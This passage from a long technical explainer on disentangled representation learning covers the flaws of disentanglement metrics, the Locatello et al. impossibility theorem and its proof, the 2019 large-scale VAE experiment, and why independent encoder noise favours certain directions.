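The other error is that MIG misses information carried only by a combination of dimensions. Let the factor v be a fair coin flip, z_1 an independent fair coin flip, and z_2 equal to 1 when v and z_1 differ and 0 when they agree. Neither z_1 nor z_2 alone carries information about v, but together they determine it. If a third dimension copies v, the MIG for v is a perfect 1, even though z_1 and z_2 jointly hold a second copy.

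Mahon and colleagues test for such hidden copies by "neuron knockout". They train a small neural network to predict a factor from the whole code, train another without the factor's matched dimension, and compare the accuracies. For a β-VAE on Shapes3D, the whole code gave an average accuracy of 99.8%, and removing the matched dimension lowered this by only 8 percentage points. The matched dimension alone reached 19.9% after an adjustment for guessing. Most of the information about the factors was therefore available elsewhere in the code. This can happen without the exact arrangement in the coin-flip example, because several weakly informative dimensions can together predict a factor accurately.

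### When the factors depend on each other

When factors are dependent, even a good code can score below 1 on both metrics, however accurately they are estimated. The fruit code with separate dimensions for type and colour separates the two factors as well as the data allow, but its MIG is only about 0.65 and its modularity is 0.88.

Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, change the definition of disentanglement to allow for this. A dimension assigned to a factor may carry information about other factors, but only information that the assigned factor already provides:

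I(z_j; other factors | v_k) = 0

Once we know that a fruit is an apple, the dimension for type should give no further clue about whether it is yellow or red, or about nuisances, which are irrelevant properties such as shadows. The dimension assigned to a factor should also contain everything that the picture reveals about that factor.

They measure these requirements with two ratios:

minimality of z_j for v_k = I(z_j; v_k) / I(z_j; x)

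sufficiency of z_j for v_k = I(z_j; v_k) / I(v_k; x)

Minimality is the share of a dimension's information that concerns the factor, and sufficiency is the share of the factor's information that the dimension captures. After binning the codes, both are the mutual information between z_j and v_k, divided by the entropy of z_j for minimality and of v_k for sufficiency. Overall minimality averages each dimension's score for its best factor, and overall sufficiency averages each factor's score for its best dimension. The fruit code scores 1 on both. The merged dimension in case C has an entropy of 4 bits and shares 2 bits with each factor, so its minimality is 0.5.

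Sufficiency is MIG without the subtraction, so duplicated factors don't lower the score. Minimality shares MIG-sup's weakness of counting every dimension equally. A noise dimension has a minimality near 0, which lowers the ideal code's score in case A from 1 to about 0.67.

Almudévar and Ortega tested the scores on constructed codes with four factors, varying how strongly the factors depended on each other. When each dimension encoded only its own factor, minimality and sufficiency were 1 at every level of dependence, but MIG, SAP, FactorVAE and modularity did not reach their maximum under strong dependence. The result at the strongest setting is weak evidence, however, because all four factors are identical there and cannot be separated.

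Researchers also disagree about how a score should respond to dependence between the factors. Almudévar and Ortega want the score of an imperfect code to rise as the factors become more dependent, because information about one factor then also reveals more about the others. Joshi and colleagues consider a change in the score spurious if it comes only from correlation between the factors. If a score rises with dependence, a model can look better on one data set than on another without separating the factors any better.

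Almudévar and Ortega trained 36 encoders on each of dSprites, MPI3D and Shapes3D and introduced dependence between the factors for the evaluation. Sufficiency kept a stable correlation with how accurately a random forest could predict a factor from one dimension and 1,000 examples, while the other scores' correlations dropped sharply. This task is close to what sufficiency measures, so the result is better evidence of its stability than of its general usefulness. Minimality correlated strongly with IRS at every level of dependence, whereas most other scores correlated with it weakly or negatively.

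Dependence between factors also matters for training methods that push code dimensions towards independence. *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning*, by Łazęcka and Szczurek (2026), proves for linear transformations of a code that enforcing independence makes the dimensions match the factors less accurately when the factors are correlated. Suppose two factors have a correlation of 0.6 and the code contains both. Without constraints, each dimension can match its factor perfectly. If the dimensions must be uncorrelated, their correlations with their factors can average at most 0.95. If each dimension must be uncorrelated with the other factor, the limit is 0.80. A score that requires complete separation would therefore favour codes that describe the factors less accurately.

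### Replacement scores

Several newer scores address particular faults in the older ones, but the older scores remain in use. *LatentVerse* (2026), a framework for evaluating representations, reports DCI, MIG and SAP, and *GDLAM* reports modularity, MIG and DCI.

InfoMEC, from *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, scores modularity, explicitness and compactness separately. It mainly addresses DCI's dependence on a trained predictor. When DCI uses decision trees, it derives each dimension's importance from how often the trees split on it. This frequency depends on the trees' settings and becomes less reliable as the code grows. InfoMEC instead calculates the mutual information between each factor and each dimension, and only its explicitness score needs a predictor. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) uses InfoMEC to avoid the possible biases of predictor-based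 scores.

InfoMEC's modularity formula, the rescaled share of the largest entry, also avoids two faults of the second step. For the matrix with 11 factors, it gives 0.78 whether the remaining 0.2 is spread out or concentrated. With eight factors, a dimension split evenly between two of them scores 0.43 and one split evenly between three scores 0.24, whereas a gap would be zero in both cases. But its modularity and compactness scores still measure one pair at a time, so they would not detect the hidden copy in the coin-flip example.

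*Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (Julka, Wang and Granitzer, 2024) proposes the exclusivity disentanglement index (EDI), which replaces the bins with a neural network that estimates mutual information. EDI divides each entry by the information that the whole code carries about the factor. For each dimension, it then subtracts the root mean square of the other entries from the largest one. EDI's modularity score adds up these differences and divides by the number of factors instead of the number of dimensions, so noise dimensions hardly affect it. But the estimator has to be trained, which brings back some of the choices that Chen and colleagues had wanted to avoid with MIG.

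*Fisher Information-based Metrics for Representation Learning* (Do, Le and colleagues, 2025) instead uses Fisher information, which measures how strongly the probability of a code changes when a factor changes slightly. Its inverse sets a lower limit on the squared error of any unbiased estimate of the factor from the code. To calculate its explicitness score, NEXF, the paper divides this limit by the factor's variance, subtracts the result from 1, and averages over the factors. If factor and noise have the same variance and contribute equally to the code, NEXF is 0.5. The score needs no bins, and it stayed close to 1 in a test where the relationship between factors and codes became strongly curved, while DCIMIG, an earlier combination of DCI and MIG, fell from about 0.9 to below 0.3.

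Their modularity score, SMODF, uses the Fisher information matrix F, whose off-diagonal entries show whether errors in estimating two factors are related:

SMODF for v_k = 1 − max over l ≠ k of |F_kl| / √(F_kk F_ll)

SMODF addresses the modularity score's weak response to partial mixing. When Do and colleagues repeated the mixing test with added noise, the modularity score was still close to 1 at α = 0.3. SMODF fell almost steadily, from 1 at α = 0 to 0.5 at α = 0.5.

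However, SMODF fails on a code whose two dimensions are the sum and difference of two factors. If both dimensions have the same amount of noise, the off-diagonal entry of F is proportional to 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, so SMODF is a perfect 1. The errors in estimating the two factors are unrelated, but each dimension still mixes both factors, and the code's MIG is 0.

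## The proof that data alone cannot single out the true factors

The sum and difference of two factors cause trouble in training as well as in scoring. Suppose two properties of a set of portraits, hair length v_1 and hair darkness v_2, are independent and each follows a standard bell curve. Define two new variables:

w_1 = (v_1 + v_2)/√2

w_2 = (v_1 − v_2)/√2

Long dark hair gives a high w_1, and long fair hair gives a high w_2. Dividing by √2 keeps both variances at 1. The covariance of w_1 and w_2 is half the difference between the variances of v_1 and v_2, and those variances are equal, so the covariance is zero. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so the new variables have exactly the same joint distribution as the old ones.

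If one program draws portraits from v_1 and v_2, a second program can start from w_1 and w_2, calculate v_1 = (w_1 + w_2)/√2 and v_2 = (w_1 − w_2)/√2, and then run the first program. For example, if v_1 is 1 and v_2 is 0.5, then w_1 is about 1.06 and w_2 is about 0.35. The second program turns these back into 1 and 0.5 and draws the same face. Any given portrait has the same probability under both programs, so even an unlimited supply of portraits contains no evidence about which pair of variables generated them.

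An encoder's disentanglement scores depend heavily on which pair of variables contains the true factors. Each of w_1 and w_2 has a correlation of 0.71 or −0.71 with each of v_1 and v_2, so any w and any v share −½ log₂(1 − 0.5) = 0.5 bits of information. An encoder that outputs v_1 and v_2 is perfectly disentangled if those are the true factors. If the true factors are w_1 and w_2, each of the encoder's dimensions shares 0.5 bits with both of them, so its MIG and modularity score are both zero. A penalty on total correlation can't favour one code over the other, because both have a total correlation of zero.

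Statisticians have known this problem for decades as factor rotation. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, describe it for classical factor analysis, which explains data as weighted sums of normal factors plus noise. They call a model identifiable if different parameter values always produce different distributions of data. Their examples of unidentifiable models include a simulated coin, which lands heads when a normal variable with mean μ and standard deviation σ is positive. The chance of heads depends only on μ/σ, so it is 84% whether both parameters are 1 or both are 2, and no number of tosses can distinguish the two cases.

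Rotation alone doesn't cause this problem when the factors are not normal. Two independent variables spread evenly between −1 and 1 fill a square, and turning the square by 45° makes a diamond. The new variables are dependent, because w_2 must be close to zero when w_1 is near its maximum. Independent component analysis (ICA), a technique for separating mixed signals, uses this dependence. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022) restates the classical result that if the data are weighted sums of independent sources, as many as there are measurements, and at most one source is normal, the data determine the sources up to their order and scale. Pictures are not weighted sums of their factors, so this guarantee doesn't apply to them, even when the factors are not normal.

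### The theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that rival factors exist whatever continuous distributions the true factors have. Let v = (v_1, …, v_d) be two or more factors with a joint density p(v) = ∏_k p(v_k), which means that they are independent. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f, from the possible values of v onto themselves, that satisfy both of these conditions:

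∂f_i(v)/∂v_j ≠ 0 for all i and j, at almost every v

P(f(v) ≤ u) = P(v ≤ u) for every u

The condition on the derivatives means that a small change in any true factor changes every rival factor in w = f(v). Locatello and colleagues therefore call v and w "completely entangled". The condition on the probabilities means that v and w have the same distribution, so the rival factors are also independent.

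Suppose an unsupervised method finds a code that separates the factors in v perfectly. The same pictures could have come from a process that samples w, applies the inverse of f and then produces the picture as before. The method's only input is the pictures, so it would have learned the same code from this process. But every dimension of that code mixes all the factors in w. The method must therefore fail for at least one of the two processes.

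### The proof

The proof constructs f by converting the factors to normal variables, rotating them and converting them back:

1. Replace each factor value v_k with F_k(v_k), the probability that the factor takes a value no greater than v_k. The result is spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each result to a standard normal variable with Φ⁻¹, where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t.
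3. Multiply the list of normal variables by an orthogonal matrix A that contains no zeros. An orthogonal matrix performs a rotation, a reflection or both. The covariance matrix of the result is AAᵀ, which is the identity matrix, so the new variables are again independent standard normals.
4. Undo the conversions by applying Φ to each variable and then the inverse of F_k.

In one line:

f(v) = F⁻¹(Φ(A Φ⁻¹(F(v))))

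For example, two true factors, v_1 and v_2, spread evenly between 0 and 1, might have the values 0.8 and 0.3. The corresponding normal values are 0.84 and −0.52. The matrix from the portrait example turns these into 0.22 and 0.97, and converting them back gives rival factors of 0.59 and 0.83. Raising v_1 to 0.9 while keeping v_2 at 0.3 changes both rival factors, to 0.70 and 0.90.

This happens at almost every point because only step 3 combines the factors, while the other steps apply an increasing function to each variable separately. By the chain rule, ∂f_i/∂v_j is A_ij multiplied by one positive slope and divided by another, so it is zero only if A_ij is zero.

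The remaining task is to find suitable matrices, for which Locatello and colleagues use a Householder transformation, a reflection defined by a single vector. Choose a number α between 0 and 0.5. Let a be the vector whose first entry is √α and whose other entries are all √((1 − α)/(d − 1)), which makes its length 1. The matrix is

A = I − 2aaᵀ

The matrix A has diagonal entries 1 − 2a_i² and off-diagonal entries −2a_i a_j. (The published proof omits the 2 in the off-diagonal expression, which doesn't affect the argument.) No entry is zero, because no a_i is zero and no a_i² equals 0.5. With two factors and α = 0.2, the rows of A are (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). Every α gives a different matrix, so there are infinitely many alternatives to the true factors.

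The conversions extend the result to distributions that lack the normal distribution's symmetry. Rotating two uniformly distributed factors directly would turn the square they fill into a diamond. In the proof, the rotation acts on normal variables and leaves their joint distribution unchanged, and step 4 then restores the square. The same steps work for a lopsided distribution or one with several peaks. Each conversion relabels the values of a single variable, which doesn't affect mutual information, so with the matrix from the portrait example, each rival shares 0.5 bits with each true factor whatever their distributions.

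"Completely entangled" factors can be almost unmixed, because the term only requires the derivatives to be nonzero. With two factors and α = 0.0001, each alternative factor has 5.6 bits of mutual information with one true factor and only 0.0003 bits with the other. For practical purposes, a code that separated these alternative factors would also separate the true ones. But α can take any value in its range, and α = 0.146 mixes the two factors equally.

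### The precedent of 1999

Researchers had already met this obstacle when they tried to extend independent component analysis (ICA) from weighted sums to nonlinear mixtures. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that the problem has infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted. Part of their argument generalises a construction that Georges Darmois published in 1952.

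For example, height and weight are dependent because taller people tend to be heavier. Suppose each person's weight is replaced with its percentile among people of the same height. These percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every height, so height and the percentile are two independent components of the data. Starting with weight, or with the sum of height and weight, would give a different pair that is also independent. Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja (2001), in *Independent Component Analysis*, explain how to extend this to any number of variables by replacing each one with its percentile among cases that have the same values on all the earlier ones.

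Their book also reports a calculation by Juan Lin that helps explain why linear mixtures are easier. A linear mixture has one table of weights for the whole data set, so data from every region help determine it. A smooth nonlinear mixture is approximately linear near any one point, but its weights change from point to point. With n sources, this leaves n(n − 1)/2 numbers undetermined at each point, or 45 for ten sources.

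Buchholz and colleagues note that the 1999 paper contained a second construction, based on functions that mix the sources but leave their joint distribution unchanged. The function f in the 2019 proof is one such function. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues describe the same sequence of conversions and rotation as a standard counterexample in nonlinear ICA in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021).

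The 2019 theorem was therefore a modest mathematical advance. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti call it "a slight variation" of Darmois's result. Locatello and colleagues write that it may not surprise readers who know the ICA literature, and they see its main novelty in the explicit construction of two sets of factors that are completely entangled with each other. Darmois's construction produces independent percentiles that usually still mix the sources, but it doesn't guarantee that every component depends on every source. The theorem also applied the older result to a newer group of methods, most of which tried to disentangle factors by making code dimensions independent. The obstacle remains central to nonlinear ICA, and *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) starts from it before turning to methods that use additional information.

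### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers only independent factors, but Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for dependent ones. Darmois's construction supports this expectation. It converts dependent factors into independent ones, which can be mixed as in the proof and then converted back, producing rivals with the same dependence as the original factors. Gresele and colleagues conclude that, for separate and unordered observations, no fixed distribution over the factors is enough to identify them. For example, knowing exactly how hair length and darkness are related in the population would not be enough to identify those two factors from such observations.

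The theorem also requires the factors to have a density, which rules out factors with a finite number of values. It therefore doesn't strictly apply to dSprites, but rival factors still exist there because all combinations of values are equally likely. For example, if v_1 and v_2 are the two positions, numbered from 0 to 31, we can define w_1 = v_1 + v_2 and w_2 = v_1 + 2v_2, starting again from 0 after 31. The pair (w_1, w_2) also takes each of the 1,024 possible combinations exactly once.

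Discrete factors with uneven probabilities can sometimes be recovered from data alone. Suppose 90% of portraits show a person without glasses and, independently, 70% show a person without a hat. The four combinations have probabilities of 63%, 27%, 7% and 3%. Only one arrangement of these numbers in a two-by-two table makes the rows and columns independent, apart from reordering the rows or columns or swapping rows with columns. Someone who could tell the four kinds of portrait apart, without knowing what distinguished them, could therefore recover the two factors from how often each kind appears. This would not work if both percentages were 50.

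More pictures cannot single out the true factors, because they only improve the estimate of the distribution of pictures, which is the same for the true factors and their rivals. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello et al., 2020) contrasts this with supervised learning, where even copying the labels of the most similar examples can approach the best possible accuracy as the data grow. The order of the data could help, since successive frames of a video contain information that separate pictures lack.

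Finally, the theorem allows any decoder, meaning any process that turns factors into pictures, whether a neural network, a graphics program or nature. This includes the decoder that the rival process needs, which first reverses f.

### Why both the model and the data matter

Locatello and colleagues argue that unsupervised disentanglement needs inductive biases in both the model and the data. These are assumptions that favour some solutions over others that fit equally well. Suppose a training method always chooses hair length and darkness over their sum and difference. This is a bias in the model, but it gives the wrong answer if the sum and difference are the true factors. The bias helps only if the data come from the kind of process that the method favours. Even if the data come from a simple and natural process, this doesn't help a method that is equally likely to choose other factors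 that fit just as well.

The theorem rules out an unsupervised method that finds the true factors for every possible process, but it gives no probability of failure on a particular data set. The β-VAE that found separate dimensions for position and size in dSprites is therefore no counterexample, though its success must depend on something more than the independence of the factors. The theorem is easy to misread as proof that unsupervised disentanglement never works, and the commentary encourages this reading when it states that "no model can find a disentangled representation" from unlabelled data alone. However, the sentence before it restricts the claim to arbitrary data sets, and the commentary later adds that some models may naturally arrive at the true factors.

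Real pictures arguably don't come from arbitrary decoders, and a decoder that begins by unscrambling its inputs seems contrived. Gresele and colleagues share this intuition and call such rivals "non-generic" because the rival decoder depends on the distribution of the factors. If long hair became more common, the program that draws portraits from hair length and darkness could stay the same, but the rival program would generally need a new f to keep its factors independent.

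This intuition is harder to turn into a test. Gresele and colleagues examined an existing criterion for whether a mechanism is suspiciously well matched to the distribution of its inputs. Every decoder passes when its inputs are spread evenly, and Darmois's construction always produces evenly spread variables, so the criterion does not rule out the rivals. Buchholz and colleagues proved that requiring the decoder to preserve volumes also leaves the factors unidentifiable, although stricter conditions can make them identifiable.

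Limiting the size of the neural network doesn't exclude the rivals either if the codes are normally distributed, as VAEs usually assume. The first layer of a typical decoder multiplies the code z by a table of weights W. Because A is orthogonal, Wz = (WAᵀ)(Az), so a decoder of the same size with the weights WAᵀ in its first layer produces the same pictures from the rotated code Az. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti point out that assuming normal codes brings back the classical rotation problem in addition to the nonlinear one. If VAE training nevertheless favors one rotation, the cause has to be another part of the method, such as the encoder, whose noise is independent in each code dimension.

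## The 2019 experiment on more than 12,000 models

The theorem does not establish how often existing methods succeed on the pictures researchers use. In the same 2019 conference paper, Locatello and colleagues tested this by training the β-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and both versions of DIP-VAE on seven data sets and computing six disentanglement scores for every model. The 2020 journal version added MPI3D as an eighth data set and the interventional robustness score (IRS) as a seventh score.

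### Six methods, six strengths, 50 seeds

For each of the six methods, the team chose six regularisation strengths and trained 50 models at each strength, changing only the random seed. This produced 1,800 models per data set, for a total of 12,600 in the conference version and 14,400 in the journal version. Repeating the work on a single graphics processor would take about 2.5 years for the conference version and 2.9 years for the journal version. The team released more than 10,000 of the trained models.

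Everything except the penalty and its strength stayed the same. Each encoder had four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, and output a mean and a variance for ten code dimensions. Each model trained for 300,000 steps on batches of 64 pictures. Earlier papers had often changed the network along with the penalty, which made it hard to tell which change had helped.

| Method | Setting varied | Values |
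|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | β | 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 16 |
| AnnealedVAE | final value of the target C | 5, 10, 25, 50, 75, 100 |
| FactorVAE | γ | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 100 |
| β-TCVAE | β | 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
| DIP-VAE-I | λ_od, with λ_d ten times as large | 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 |
| DIP-VAE-II | λ_od, with λ_d equal to it | 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 |

With β = 1, the β-VAE and the β-TCVAE both reduce to the ordinary VAE, so a sixth of the models in each group share the same objective, and some overlap in their scores is inevitable. FactorVAE's γ values correspond to β-TCVAE's β values of 11 to 101 (β = γ + 1), which are all higher than any β tried for β-TCVAE. A difference between these two methods could therefore come from the strength of the penalty as easily as from how each estimates total correlation.

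### Overlapping scores

The methods' score ranges overlapped heavily. Some methods reached higher maximum scores on a particular data set, but no method was consistently better across data sets and scores. The clearest exception was DIP-VAE-I, which consistently had a lower IRS than the other methods but was comparable on the other scores.

Much of the spread in scores within each method came from the random seed. On Cars3D, Locatello and colleagues plotted the scores of the 50 models at each regularization strength separately. In many cases, a lucky run at a poor strength beat an unlucky run at a good one.

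To quantify this, the team measured how well a model's method alone predicts its score. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average score of all models trained with that method. The "variance explained" is the proportion by which these predictions reduce the squared error, compared with predicting the overall average for every model. The team then repeated the calculation with a separate average for each combination of method and strength. Models within a combination differ only in their seed, so the seed accounts for the remaining variance.

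Suppose two methods are each trained with two random seeds at each penalty strength. Method A scores 0.1 and 0.3 with a weak penalty, and 0.3 and 0.5 with a strong one. Method B scores 0.2 and 0.4 with a weak penalty, and 0.4 and 0.6 with a strong one. The overall average is 0.35, and the squared distances from it add up to 0.18. Predicting 0.3 for every A and 0.4 for every B reduces the sum to 0.16, so the method explains 0.02/0.18 = 11% of the variance. Predicting the average of each combination reduces the sum to 0.08, so method and strength together explain 56%, and the seed accounts for the other 44%.

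In the conference version, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance, averaged over all scores and data sets. Method and regularization strength together explained 59%, leaving 41% for the seed. Locatello and colleagues conclude that seeds and settings seem to matter more than the choice of method. This is true of seed and strength combined, which account for 63%, but strength adds only 22 percentage points, less than the method explains alone.

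The text of the journal version repeats the figures of 37% and 59%, but the entries in its table average 43% and 64%. Most of the difference comes from IRS, for which the method alone explains 71% of the variance, and the method and strength together explain 90%. Without IRS, the averages are 38% and 60%.

Such percentages can be used to estimate roughly how often a comparison of single runs favors the option with the lower average. The estimate assumes that the averages of the combinations are normally distributed, as are the scores around each average. If method and strength explain 59% of the variance, and one model is trained with each of two randomly chosen combinations, the combination with the lower average will score higher about 22% of the time. If two methods are compared in this way, with random strengths, the method with the lower average will score higher about 29% of the time.

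### MIG and modularity

The percentages of variance explained differ widely between scores and between data sets, which the averages don't show. The table gives the journal version's percentages for MIG and the modularity score. The conference version has nearly the same figures, such as 26% and 72% for MIG on dSprites.

| Data set | MIG: method | MIG: method and strength | Modularity: method | Modularity: method and strength |
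|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 27% | 71% | 30% | 38% |
| Coloured dSprites | 25% | 75% | 24% | 40% |
| Noisy-dSprites | 10% | 29% | 43% | 53% |
| *Scream* dSprites | 45% | 66% | 61% | 68% |
| Cars3D | 34% | 60% | 35% | 49% |
| Shapes3D | 21% | 57% | 27% | 48% |
| SmallNORB | 72% | 89% | 62% | 73% |
| MPI3D | 45% | 56% | 45% | 62% |

On dSprites, including the strength raises the explained variance by 44 percentage points for MIG but by only 8 for modularity. Method and strength together explain most of the variance in MIG on this dataset, but 62% of the variance in modularity still depends on the seed. On Noisy-dSprites, the seed accounts for 71% of the variance in MIG.

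Measurement error is unlikely to be the main reason for the seed's influence. Locatello and colleagues computed the scores twice, using 10,000 examples each time, and the two rankings of the models were similar. With only 100 examples, the rankings were much less stable.

A high percentage for the method doesn't necessarily mean that the methods differ in general. For the BetaVAE score, the method explains 90% of the variance on the *Scream* version of dSprites and 1% on Cars3D. AnnealedVAE performed poorly on the *Scream* pictures, and one failing method can be enough to produce a high percentage. The percentages also depend on the chosen strengths, since including a few values that work very badly would make strength look more important. They don't measure how large the differences are, so the seed can account for nearly all the variance even if all the models have almost the same score.

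### No rule for choosing the strength

For each method and data set, the team plotted the median score of the 50 seeds against the strength of the penalty. The best strength depended on the data set and the score, so users could not rely on a rule such as always choosing a stronger penalty or using one fixed value for each method. Good settings on dSprites carried over consistently only to its coloured version.

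Locatello and colleagues don't explain why no rule emerged, but a possible reason is the trade-off between independence and information. The less a factor matters for rebuilding the picture, the sooner a stronger penalty makes the encoder discard it. The same β can therefore be mild for one data set and destructive for another. In the sample reconstructions, for example, the dSprites shapes remained recognisable on a noisy background but not on a patch of *The Scream*.

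Even with a reliable rule for setting the strength, the user would still have to choose among runs with different seeds. Computing the disentanglement scores requires labels. Locatello and colleagues add that anyone who has labels could use them in training, and should then compare the result with supervised methods. They also object to trying several settings and reporting the best score, which shows that a good model exists but doesn't help a user find it.

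### Why the training measures did not help

The team tested four quantities that are available without labels for every trained model: the reconstruction error, the Kullback–Leibler penalty, the ordinary VAE objective (which combines the two) and the total correlation of the sampled codes. For each data set, they checked whether these quantities ranked the models in a similar order to the disentanglement scores. They found some correlations but no clear pattern, and concluded that ranking models by these quantities was unlikely to work in practice. IRS correlated more strongly with the quantities on most data sets, but it agrees poorly with the other disentanglement scores.

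The portrait example from the proof helps explain the failure. A code that stores the sum and difference of hair length and hair darkness has the same total correlation as one that stores the two factors separately, and a suitable decoder can rebuild the pictures equally well from either. A low reconstruction error therefore shows that the code contains the information, but not how that information is arranged.

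Raising the penalty strength β usually worsens reconstruction and lowers the Kullback–Leibler penalty, whether or not doing so separates the factors. Ranking models by either quantity therefore largely sorts them by β. Disentanglement often peaks at an intermediate β, so choosing a model from either end of the ranking is risky.

Chen and colleagues found a strong association between low total correlation and high MIG for β-TCVAE. That doesn't contradict this result, because they compared averages over 40 random starts. Changing β can move both averages together even if total correlation doesn't predict which of the 40 runs is best. Locatello and colleagues' results were similar when they used the mean codes instead of the sampled ones.

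### Limits of the study

The factors in these mostly synthetic images were few, independent, evenly distributed and discrete, and no hidden cause influenced several of them at once. Locatello and colleagues call this a "toy scenario". They tested only images.

The shared network made the comparison fairer but narrower. The study didn't vary the number of layers, the activation function, the size of the code, the optimiser or the way of measuring reconstruction error. Its conclusion that the objective matters less therefore applies only to the penalty, since every method used the same reconstruction term. The team acknowledges that some methods might have done better with other penalty strengths. The highest β for the β-VAE was 16, for instance, whereas Higgins and colleagues had used values up to 250 on some data. The team had fixed the six strengths in advance because adding more after seeing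 the results would have biased the comparison.

The team wrote all the methods and scores from scratch because few official versions were available, and some details differ from the original papers. The largest change was the batch size of 64, compared with 2,048 in the original β-TCVAE experiments and 400 for DIP-VAE. They cite a test by Chen and colleagues in which small batches made no significant difference for β-TCVAE, but they cite no such test for DIP-VAE, which estimates covariances from each batch. For two unrelated dimensions with a variance of 1, the typical error in the covariance is about 0.125 with 64 pictures and 0.05 with 400. DIP-VAE squares these errors and sums them over all pairs of dimensions, so the smaller batches may have disadvantaged it. The team also left out a term that the original DIP-VAE-II used on some data sets.

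### Dependent factors and larger networks

Träuble, Creager and colleagues (*On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, 2020) tested how much the results depend on the factors being independent. They used the same six methods, with six strengths and five seeds each, but correlated two factors in the training pictures. On Shapes3D, for example, large objects mostly appeared at one end of the range of viewing angles and small objects at the other. This part of their study included 2,880 models.

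A score measured how hard it was to separate each pair of factors in the code, with higher numbers meaning more mixing. When size and viewing angle were most strongly dependent in Shapes3D, that pair averaged 0.38, compared with a median of 0.09 for the other pairs. Without dependence, both figures were 0.08. The effect was weaker on dSprites (0.17 against 0.13) and MPI3D (0.20 against 0.16). Of the 180 models trained on the strongly dependent Shapes3D pictures, even the one with the best DCI disentanglement used two dimensions that each mixed size and angle.

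Träuble and colleagues also proved that the usual objective can work against disentanglement when factors are correlated. A VAE assumes that the code dimensions are independent. If each dimension matched one factor, the model would generate all combinations of size and angle, including those that never occur in the data. To reproduce the data exactly, it has to mix the two factors. The factors in the 2019 study were independent, so the task was easier for these methods than it would be on most real data.

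The choice of network may have had the opposite effect, at least on more complex pictures. *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (2020) introduced a set of one million high-resolution simulated pictures of a robot, with seven partly dependent factors, and reported that existing methods could perform well on them after the network was scaled up. Poor results with the small shared network therefore do not prove that a penalty is unsuitable for complex pictures.

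### Other objectives and newer methods

Michlo, Klein and James (2022), in *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement*, examined the reconstruction loss, which the 2019 study kept fixed. They argue that disentanglement in VAEs comes mainly from the interaction between the data and this loss. They built a data set with intuitive factors on which leading methods failed, then made disentanglement possible again by changing how the model measures reconstruction error. This is compatible with the 2019 finding that the choice among six penalties matters little, but it contradicts any broader claim that the objective is unimportant.

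The finding also doesn't extend to every later method. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* compares eight methods on MPI3D, using ten seeds for each. The average FactorVAE score was 0.15 for FactorVAE, 0.18 for β-TCVAE, and 0.71 for the paper's own method, which had a spread of 0.06 between seeds. On Cars3D, the new method scored 0.88 and FactorVAE 0.91, a difference well within the spread between seeds. The comparison comes from the new method's developers, but a gap as large as the one on MPI3D is unlikely to be due to lucky seeds.

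### Does the seed still matter?

The seed still mattered in *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* (2026), which trained each model with ten seeds and found that the codes differed markedly between seeds for both the ordinary VAE and the β-VAE. For each of these two families, the paper reports only the seed with the lowest reconstruction error, and acknowledges that this shows the best case instead of the expected one. Reconstruction error was not a reliable guide to disentanglement in the 2019 study, so the selected run may not be the most disentangled.

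Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, attribute part of the variation to the scores themselves. A score measures a model against one set of factors, although several may be reasonable. Colour, for example, can be described by hue and saturation or by amounts of red, green and blue, and a model that learns one description loses points if the score is based on the other. But they argue that well-disentangled runs of the same method on the same data tend to find the same factors. If so, a mismatch with the factors used for scoring would lower the scores of all these runs alike, and could explain little of the difference between seeds.

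Duan and colleagues' main result challenges the claim that good runs can't be recognised without labels. They took the models that Locatello and colleagues had trained on dSprites and Shapes3D and ranked each one by how closely its code resembled the codes of other runs. The average rank correlation with four label-based scores was 0.54, compared with 0.67 among those scores. The failure of the training measures in 2019 therefore doesn't rule out selection without labels, since those measures are calculated for each model separately, without checking whether other runs produced the same code.

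## The assumptions that let some models separate factors anyway

If well-disentangled runs keep finding the same factors, something must favour those factors over the alternatives in the impossibility theorem. In *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019) traced this preference to the encoder adding noise to each code dimension independently, a choice that most people make for convenience. Burgess and colleagues had already suspected this.

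### How independent noise favours certain directions

A decoder can undo any rotation of the codes, so rotating the mean codes doesn't change their reconstructions. If the noise could rotate too, the penalty would also stay the same, and the objective would not favour any rotation. But the encoder outputs only one variance per dimension, so it can't produce noise that is correlated between dimensions. Noise that is weak along one axis and strong along another becomes correlated when it rotates. The encoder therefore has to use different noise, which usually makes the reconstructions worse.

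A linear decoder with two code dimensions shows the effect. Suppose that raising z_1 by 1 changes the picture by a distance of 10, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Raising z_2 by 1 changes it by a distance of 1, in a perpendicular direction. (Two changes are perpendicular if multiplying them pixel by pixel and adding up the products gives zero.) The noise then adds an average squared error of

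100σ_1² + σ_2²

The penalty discourages small noise because it contains the term −½ ln σ_j² for each dimension. Suppose these terms add up to 4.6 nats, which fixes the product σ_1²σ_2² at 0.0001. The error then has a minimum of 0.2, reached when its two parts are equal, with σ_1² = 0.001 and σ_2² = 0.1.

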